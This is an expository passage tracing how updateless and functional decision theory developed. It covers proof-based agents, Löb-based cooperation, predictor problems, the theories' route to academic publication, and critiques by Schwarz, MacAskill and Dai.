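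The same argument applies to the choice between $5 and $10. A proof that action 2 pays nothing, combined with the genuine proof that it pays $10, would yield a proof that the agent doesn't take action 2. The agent would respond by taking it.

If S is sound, the agent never has to carry out step 1. The rule works by preventing S from proving what the agent will do, even though the agent's code and the oracle's answers determine it. Slepnev at first wrote that a spurious proof would make S inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. S can't determine what the oracle answers, so it could prove a falsehood about the agent and still be consistent.

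An ordinary computer can approximate the model if proof lengths are limited again. If the agent considers only payoff theorems with proofs up to length n, two conflicting theorems about the same action combine into a proof, slightly longer than 2n, that the agent won't take that action. Step 1 therefore has to search proofs up to somewhat longer than 2n to catch every conflict. The genuine payoff proofs still have to fit within n, so the programmer again has to guess a suitable limit.

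*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (January 2012) describes another variant, which replaces exact utilities with minimum ones. The agent spends a fixed time looking for proofs that an action yields *at least* u, then takes the action with the highest proven minimum. If the proof system is sound, the minimum for the action it takes must be correct. In Newcomb's problem, the agent will prove that one-boxing yields at least 1,000,000. The action it takes must therefore yield at least that much, and only one-boxing does in this world program. Such an agent can act even when it can't calculate an action's exact utility.

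*Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (Nisan, 2012) replaced the programs and their oracle with formulas of Peano arithmetic. This version puts the whole argument into one well-understood formal language, but it is no easier to run, since the formulas generally describe something no computer can calculate.

### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Slepnev had already applied Löb's theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2010. Slepnev's program searches for a proof that it and its opponent will make the same move, cooperating if it finds one and defecting otherwise. By contrast, the program in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium compares its opponent's code with its own and cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

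Suppose two such programs play each other. They were written by different people and search for proofs up to different maximum lengths. Let X be the statement "both programs make the same move".

1. If X has a proof short enough for both programs to find, both will cooperate.
2. They will then have made the same move, so X is true.
3. The formal system can follow these two steps, so it proves "if X has a short enough proof, then X".
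4. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that X does have such a proof, provided the limits are generous enough. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Neither program has to simulate the other, which would never finish, because each simulation would contain another. They also don't need to trust each other. Against a program that always defects, a proof of X would make Slepnev's program cooperate, and X would then be false. A consistent system therefore has no such proof for it to find, and it defects. (X is then true after all, since both have defected, but the program can't find a proof of it.)

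The program does less well against one that always cooperates. In that case X means "I cooperate". If X is provable, the program cooperates and X is true, so by Löb's theorem X is provable. The program therefore cooperates and, with Hofstadter's payoffs, gets $3 when it could safely have defected and got $5.

This program doesn't weigh payoffs. Slepnev had written it to cooperate when it can prove the two moves match. The agent of August 2010, which does compare payoffs, cooperates with an exact copy because the world program calls agent() twice, and it's easy to prove that cooperating pays $3 and defecting $1. A reader suggested that two differently written agents of this type would cooperate too, by an argument like the one above. Slepnev found a gap in this suggestion, because proving that such an agent will cooperate requires showing both that it will find a proof that cooperating pays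 $3 and that it won't find a proof that defecting pays more. To show the second, the formal system must assume its own consistency.

Nesov suggested that the agent should stop searching and cooperate as soon as it proves that cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting. Slepnev thought this would probably work, but only because the rule favors cooperation. The agent would act on a proof that cooperating is better, but not on a proof that defecting is.

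They made even less progress when the players' payoffs differed. Suppose mutual cooperation pays one player $3 and the other $4. Each agent tries to maximize a different payoff and so looks for different theorems, which makes it hard to prove that their moves will match. Slepnev doubted that any single payoff-maximizing program could handle such games in general. If one did, it would also give a unique solution to every bargaining problem in which the players can't make side payments to each other, and game theorists had looked for such a solution without success.

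### The agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010, according to Timelines Wiki, Drescher sent the mailing list a version of Newcomb's problem in which more computing power leaves the agent worse off. Slepnev published it on LessWrong in May 2011 as "agent simulates predictor".

Drescher's predictor knows only that the agent runs UDT and how much computing power it has, and it reasons from those facts instead of simulating the agent. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor in full, so it does, and learns the prediction. Once calculated, the prediction is the same whichever action the agent considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the second box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have treated the prediction as depending on its own choice and received $1,000,000.

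Dai had run into the same difficulty in 2009, when he considered a UDT agent that could simulate its opponent. Under UDT, an agent does not update on its observations, but the theory has no such rule for the results of the agent's own calculations.

One reader of Slepnev's post asked whether the agent could prove that relying on long proofs would leave it with only $1,000, and so avoid them. The answer was that it could prove this but couldn't use that proof. Finding the long proof does no harm if the agent then ignores it, but Slepnev's agent had no rule for ignoring a valid proof.

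A 2015 post on the Alignment Forum, *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, shows that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends heavily on whether the agent or the predictor can trust the other's reasoning. It uses two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the standard axioms of set theory). ZFC is stronger and can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

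Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic. The agent knows that whatever the predictor proves is true, so it can prove that the second box is full if and only if it takes one box. It finds no proof that any choice pays $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

If the two systems are swapped, the agent can still trace the predictor's calculation step by step, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is reliable. If the predictor has filled the box, the agent can prove that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, the first proof it finds is that two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove that it will, so the box is empty.

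In a comment, one reader suggested that two-boxing might be correct in the second case, since the agent can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent. The reader still worried that the agent can prove that one-boxing pays nothing and can't prove that it pays $1,000,000. The chicken rule doesn't remove this worry, because "If I take one box, I get nothing" follows from a correct calculation of what is in the box, not from a proof that the agent won't take one box.

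### Choosing before calculating

Dai proposed a remedy, UDT2, on the mailing list in 2011. UDT1.1 chooses a policy before taking any observation into account. UDT2 also chooses before doing most of its calculation. It uses a small part of its computing power to choose a program, then runs that program with the rest.

In Drescher's problem, the agent can't yet simulate the predictor during the short first stage, but it can reason, roughly as the predictor does, that agents committed to one-boxing find a full box. It therefore chooses a program that takes one box, whatever that program later works out about the prediction.

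UDT2 is also relevant to a variant of counterfactual mugging, raised by Nesov in 2009, that replaces the coin with a fact of arithmetic. Suppose Omega uses a distant digit of pi that you have never calculated, and asks you to pay because the digit is even. Omega would have given you the reward if the digit had been odd.

Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can treat it like a coin toss, so a UDT agent with little computing power pays. A more powerful one can calculate the digit and refuses to pay, because its mathematical intuition then gives "odd" no weight, even though the agent has never updated on an observation. But if the weaker agent could build the stronger one, it would want to build one that pays. So UDT is reflectively inconsistent about facts of arithmetic, just as TDT is about coin tosses.

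UDT2 pays if its first stage is too short to calculate the digit, but it is hard to decide how short that stage should be. With a real coin, the natural starting point is the probabilities that the agent held before it observed anything. Arithmetic has no equivalent, because an agent that ignored everything it could calculate wouldn't be able to compare policies at all. Few people would pay if Omega based the game on whether 2 + 2 is even and claimed that it would have rewarded them had 2 + 2 been odd. Yet the distant digit is just as fixed as that sum and only takes longer to work out. Dai later acknowledged that if the first stage is too short, its estimates may be so poor that it picks a terrible program, and if it is too long, it may calculate the facts it was supposed to choose without knowing.

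### Fair problems and the rest

In early 2012, a comment on the halting-oracle post defined a decision problem as "fair" if there are easy proofs of what each action leads to. Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs are fair in this sense, and the model provably gives the answers its designers wanted in both. According to the comment, there was no good account of problems that are even slightly unfair, such as Drescher's problem or a Prisoner's Dilemma with unequal payoffs.

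The result is narrow because fair problems make it easy to find out what depends on the choice, which is otherwise the hard part of choosing. The model still shows that a deterministic agent can consider, without contradiction, actions it won't take, which nobody had shown by 2009.

Stiennon's post ended with open questions about how to handle infinitely many actions, how agents could reason under uncertainty, whether an ordinary computer could run them, and in what sense they were optimal. Uncertainty mattered most for Dai's theory, which weights outcomes by probability, whereas the proof-based agents gave up when they couldn't prove what an action would yield. In August 2012, Fallenstein tried to supply the missing probabilities in "A model of UDT with a concrete prior over logical statements". Slepnev was still writing about how to choose these probabilities in September 2013, after a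 MIRI workshop on the subject.

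## How did the ideas reach academic journals, and what did philosophers object?

Until 2013, work on TDT and UDT appeared almost entirely outside academic journals. Dai set out his theory in LessWrong posts, Drescher and Nesov made several of their main points in comments, and SIAI published Yudkowsky's long paper on TDT. Some discussion took place on a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop. According to Timelines Wiki, Dai proposed UDT2 there in 2011, but the public descriptions the wiki cites are Slepnev's from September 2013 and Dai's from January 2014.

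### Why the authors published so little

Before Yudkowsky's long paper came out, a LessWrong commenter called TDT "vaporware", meaning software that is advertised but never released. Another cited the academic rule that unpublished work doesn't count. Yudkowsky replied that Dai and others had understood the theory from what he had posted. He had little patience for academic status games, and expected that if he produced a journal article, the same critics would ask for prominent supporters, and then for the agreement of the whole field. He was also writing a book, which he considered more important.

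Dai complained that he could get an intuitive grasp of TDT and ideas for further research from the summary, but couldn't check the theory for flaws. If the theory had a flaw, a reader trying to rebuild it from Yudkowsky's list of ingredients would get stuck without knowing whether the mistake was Yudkowsky's or their own. Dai thought a published description should be detailed enough for readers to find any flaws.

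Yudkowsky answered that he could formalize only part of the theory. His equation for the decision rule contained a black box, and he couldn't describe logical uncertainty as rigorously as Pearl had described causal graphs. He didn't want to hide these gaps behind mathematical notation, as he thought causal decision theorists had done. That is a good reason not to present a theory as finished, but it doesn't answer Dai's request for enough detail to see where the gaps were.

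Dai and Nesov both thought a clear explanation mattered more than a journal's approval. Dai pointed out that one of his cryptographic designs had about eighty citations, although he had only posted it to a mailing list and his home page. But he warned Yudkowsky that SIAI couldn't ignore status so easily, because it depended on donors, and most of them had no other way to judge its research.

Slepnev tried to write up some of his results as an article but gave up. He disliked guessing which steps readers would find difficult, and thought journals required too much filler about why a subject matters. Dai's opinion that publishing UDT might be dangerous had also influenced him. Luke Muehlhauser of SIAI offered to write the missing explanation with two other writers.

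Dai described himself as confused and conflicted about publication. He thought it could do good if SIAI remained associated with the ideas and used them to draw attention to the risks of AI, but it might also attract people who only wanted interesting technical results. He thought academics would most likely either ignore UDT or adopt it and forget the concern about AI, perhaps while using it to make their own systems more capable.

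Someone may also have tried to hire a philosophy professor to write up TDT. Timelines Wiki lists this among events to add, but the entry ends in a question mark and gives no name or date.

### From proofs to a named theory

The first of the later papers, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", built on Slepnev's work and studied programs that play the game. Six authors, including LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, circulated it in 2013 and 2014. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Like Slepnev's program, FairBot cooperates with differently written versions of itself, but it also needlessly cooperates with a program that always cooperates. A second program, PrudentBot, fixes this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot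 and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

In April 2014, Daniel Hintze of Arizona State University compared CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT1.1 in "Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas". According to Timelines Wiki, he used Parfit's hitchhiker and a case that resembles counterfactual mugging. He measured performance by an agent's expected utility before it enters the problem. By that measure, a TDT agent does better than CDT and EDT agents because it pays the driver, and a UDT1.1 agent does better than a TDT agent because it also pays in the second case.

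By 2016, Yudkowsky was using the term *logical decision theory* for the family of theories that treat a choice as the output of a computation, including TDT and every version of UDT. This let him explain what they had in common without choosing between them.

In 2017 MIRI, as SIAI was now called, published two papers under a narrower name, *functional decision theory* (FDT). Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wrote the first, which MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced on 18 March. The Journal of Philosophy printed it as Levinstein and Soares (2020), *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in May 2020, almost eleven years after Dai's first post on UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares posted the second, longer paper on 13 October 2017. A philosophy journal rejected it.

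### What functional decision theory kept and dropped

Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to choose the act a that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

V is the utility of the outcome, P gives the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. "FDT(P, G, x)" is a node in the graph that stands for the theory's output given those inputs. "Do" applies Pearl's surgery to that node.

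| | TDT | UDT1.1 | FDT (2017 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an observation | Changes the agent's probabilities | Selects an answer from the chosen policy | Changes which output node the agent sets |
| What the agent chooses | An output | A whole policy | An output |
| How it works out what follows | A graph with nodes for computations | Mathematical intuition | A graph with nodes for computations |

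FDT kept TDT's graph and its intervention on the output of a computation, but followed UDT in dropping the step in which the agent updates on its observations. The observation x in FDT has the same role as the input X in Dai's first version of UDT.

The formula doesn't include UDT1.1's choice of a whole policy. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version that chooses policies, but that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The printed formula is therefore closest to UDT1 with a TDT graph, and could have the same difficulty as UDT1 when two numbered copies must choose different letters.

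FDT also dropped Dai's list of possible world programs and replaced his mathematical intuition with the graph. The graph makes the assumptions easier to see, but someone still has to supply them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems *subjunctively depend* on a function when both compute it, as two calculators do when they add the same numbers. They had no general method for discovering such dependencies from observation and experiment, and called finding one perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

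The paper doesn't cover anthropic reasoning, Dai's original subject. Its nine dilemmas also leave out counterfactual mugging, although that case had prompted much of the interest in updateless choice. An FDT agent would pay in that case, as a UDT agent does.

### New cases against the older theories

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a single theory that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and also smokes in the lesion case, but they advised philosophers to abandon that case. If everyone follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. The case only works if the agent lives among people who decide differently and doesn't know that they do.

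They replaced it with XOR blackmail, a problem from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. You hear a rumor that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends you a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that it sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't.

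If you have the letter and pay, you can infer that you have no termites. An EDT agent therefore pays, even if it knows its own beliefs and desires perfectly, so Eells's tickle defense doesn't help. But paying doesn't affect whether you have termites. Let p be the chance that you have them. A policy of paying costs you p × $1,000,000 for the termites plus (1 − p) × $1,000 for the predictor, because under that policy the letter comes only when you have no termites. A policy of refusing costs only p × $1,000,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

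Against CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares used a version of Gibbard and Harper's story about Death in Damascus. Survival is worth $1,000,000, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and Death is never wrong. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find it anywhere and saves the $1,000 by staying. A CDT agent that follows Joyce's account of deliberation ends up 50.05% confident that it will stay. It treats Death's location as independent of its own, so it values staying at

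(0.4995 × $1,000,000) + $1,000 = $500,500.

CDT also values fleeing at $500,500. Somebody then offers the agent, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Using the coin gives the agent a real 50% chance of survival, but CDT values that at $500,500 too, so the agent won't pay for the coin and dies. This case is more forceful than the usual one because the CDT agent believes Death will find it if it doesn't use the coin, yet it chooses without taking that belief into account.

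In a third case, FDT gives a different answer from both older theories. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, so they pay, and the blackmailer can predict that they will.

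An FDT agent considers what would follow if its output for the input "I have been blackmailed" were "refuse". The blackmailer would then probably have left it alone. If e is the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, while paying costs $1,000. The agent therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even after receiving the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

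### A referee's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the longer paper for the journal that rejected it. He had recommended another major revision, but the editors turned the paper down because it still had serious problems after one round. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) published parts of his report and separately explained why he thought the theory was wrong.

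Schwarz imagined that you could pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep a secret that would ruin you. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you know you will never face such a situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thought refusing would be insane, since you *are* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He admitted that this was not much of an objection, because neither side could prove its judgment from neutral premises.

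Yudkowsky and Soares had hoped to avoid a clash of intuitions by comparing how much utility agents get by following each theory. They argued that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every problem that is "fair" in roughly the sense Yudkowsky had used for TDT. Schwarz answered that the result depends on what one compares. Among people who have already received a blackmail letter, those who pay do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive such letters.

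A commenter replied that if the predictor is perfect, nobody who follows FDT ever receives the letter, and if the predictor is only very good, such cases are too rare to outweigh the benefit. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was which theory gives better results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. Each test favors the theory it resembles, because Schwarz's fixes the agent's situation before comparing the acts, as CDT does, while the commenter's lets the situation vary with the agent's policy, as FDT does.

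Another reply, from a LessWrong writer called dxu, was that the story doesn't establish whether "you" are the real person or a hypothetical one the blackmailer is considering, and that your decision settles which. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but found no argument that it should matter to a rational choice.

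Schwarz's own counterexample, Procreation, is harder to answer. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would still much rather exist than not. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them, even though this makes you miserable. A CDT agent in your position has no children and a better life. The commenter objected that the family line must begin with someone whose father didn't face this choice, but the case needs only one earlier generation. A defender of FDT could say that people who are never born do badly under CDT, but it is strange to include people who don't exist when averaging how well agents do.

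Schwarz also argued that agents can resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins in the prisoner's dilemma without following FDT. A designer could instead give a CDT agent different desires, such as enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, or concern for the other prisoner. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thought that situation almost never arises. Yudkowsky and Soares expected such situations to become common among AI systems, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

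### Supposing what is mathematically false

Schwarz's report focused on the counterpossibles in FDT, such as the supposition that it recommends two boxes. He pointed out that when mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, "if FDT recommended two boxes, the million would be there" is as acceptable as "if FDT recommended two boxes, the million would be gone".

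Yudkowsky and Soares had called the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They observed that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. But mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the FDT agent in the paper is almost certain that it will take one box and must still be able to consider what would happen if it took two. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the case most important to the theory.

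Schwarz wondered why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. They replied that the agent would also have to imagine every predictor forecasting the new function's output, so the original problem would return. Their reply seems right for a predictor who has already worked out what FDT recommends, but it is less convincing for one who examines the agent directly, because if the agent were different, that predictor would have examined something different.

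Schwarz also complained that the paper he refereed didn't mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, both of which closely resemble FDT. The version posted online names Spohn, Meacham, Drescher, Dai and Gauthier's 1994 article among its forerunners, but not Fisher.

### A bomb and a minus sign

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a second critique, *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), after Carl Shulman suggested a quick way to find out why academic decision theorists and people in the rationality community disagreed. MacAskill described his critique as sloppier than a philosophy paper and "pretty negative about FDT".

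His best-known example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take that box. The right one is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right box. She was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You can see the bomb, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you later. Under FDT, you should take the left box, even though the bomb will kill you.

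Defenders reply that taking the left box is the better policy. Someone who would take it even after seeing a bomb there saves $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Before the prediction, that is a good bet for anyone who values their life at less than about 10²⁶ dollars. The arithmetic is correct, but MacAskill can answer, as Parfit answered Gauthier, that a disposition can be worth having even when it is irrational to act on it, and this answer is hard to reject when the bomb is in plain view.

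MacAskill also argued that it is indeterminate which function a physical system computes. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when yours doesn't. The two machines compute different functions if minus signs mean the same in both countries, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of yours. The machines' internal workings don't determine which description is correct, yet FDT's advice depends on which systems compute your decision function. Hanson had made a related objection to TDT in 2009.

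One answer is that an agent doesn't need to decide whether the calculators compute the "same" function. Under either description, an exact rule lets it work out one display from the other, so its graph can represent both as depending on a single sum. This answer helps less with a person who reasons somewhat like you, because no exact rule links your choices and the theory has to specify how much theirs depends on yours.

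### Dai's second thoughts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that MIRI had perhaps been wrong to present FDT, which he considered a variant of UDT, as a clear advance. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had said that this line of thought revealed new problems. He was "really not sure at this point" whether UDT was on the right track.

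He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve, or hoping that others would solve, before he mostly left the subject:

- People seem to have *indexical* values, which means that they care especially about whichever person they happen to be. UDT's utility function leaves no room for this.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before their rivals do. The race includes how far each has calculated, and nobody has shown how to ignore the results of one's own calculations in the right way.
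- UDT treats different views about anthropic probability as different preferences, and Dai no longer knew if that was correct or where such preferences would come from.
- A CDT agent can do better than the TDT or UDT agents around it if they can't tell which player it is.
- Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
- Humans can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should judge whether their decisions are linked to other people's.
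- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what would follow from a logically impossible choice.

In a comment, Dai then withdrew part of his criticism of MIRI. He wrote that he didn't think he had objected to this presentation when MIRI sent him drafts, and that UDT had looked like a clear advance early on because it seemed to solve several problems at once.

Vanessa Kosoy, who had her own mathematical theory of agents, replied that the problems were open but that her work increasingly supported the intuition behind UDT, though not any of its existing formal versions. She argued that no theory can be best against every opponent. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Any sensible theory swerves to avoid a rock, but two agents that follow the same theory must share the risk of swerving fairly, so a rock does better against such an agent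 than a second such agent would. Dai thought this missed his point, since a rock doesn't follow a decision theory, while a CDT agent does and seems to have a good reason not to switch to UDT. He remained reluctant to lower his estimate of the probability that UDT had been a wrong turn.

The first problem on Dai's list also bears on MacAskill's bomb. A commenter in another LessWrong exchange suggested that FDT agents act as though they valued all their copies equally, including the many who never see a bomb, while CDT agents care only about the copy they find themselves to be. The choice between the theories would then be mostly a matter of values. Dai called this a fair point but denied that the dispute was only about words. He argued that anyone with indexical values who could edit their own mind would have a reason to give those values up, so he didn't think "just use CDT" was a satisfactory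 answer. Another reader objected that an FDT agent cooperates with its twin without caring about the twin. That is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating also benefits the agent, but the agent who takes the bomb gets no such benefit.

### Work since the journal article

Economists have given FDT a little attention. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the behavior of FDT, CDT and EDT agents in an evolutionary setting. Philosophers and statisticians are still writing about Newcomb's problem, but recent papers don't show them converging on FDT.

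Yudkowsky and Soares had wanted a formal way to compare decision theories. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes comparing them by the average utility of the agents who follow each one. Without further assumptions, this measure doesn't determine which theory is best. If the agents' models are correct, and a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends, then CDT is better than EDT, and another theory, PDT, is optimal. The second assumption resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of a fair problem, so this result also doesn't cover cases where predictors reward people for how they think.

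In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), Radford Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, defends CDT by asking how a predictor could work. He describes predictors that use statistical patterns among the participants and need only today's technology. They are accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but Neal argues that one should take both. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as he argues it would be on a functionalist view of the mind, then CDT itself recommends one box, by Finney's 2002 argument that you might be the simulation.

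FDT and Neal's version of CDT probably agree about both kinds of predictor. A predictor that goes by your age or school grades isn't computing your decision function, so by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition its forecast is only correlated with your choice. An FDT agent should therefore take both boxes. The theories disagree about the Prisoner's Dilemma and voting. Neal holds that a person with the motives usually assumed should defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and stay at home rather than vote. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten FDT agents who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. All ten vote, because each expects the others to reason the same way.
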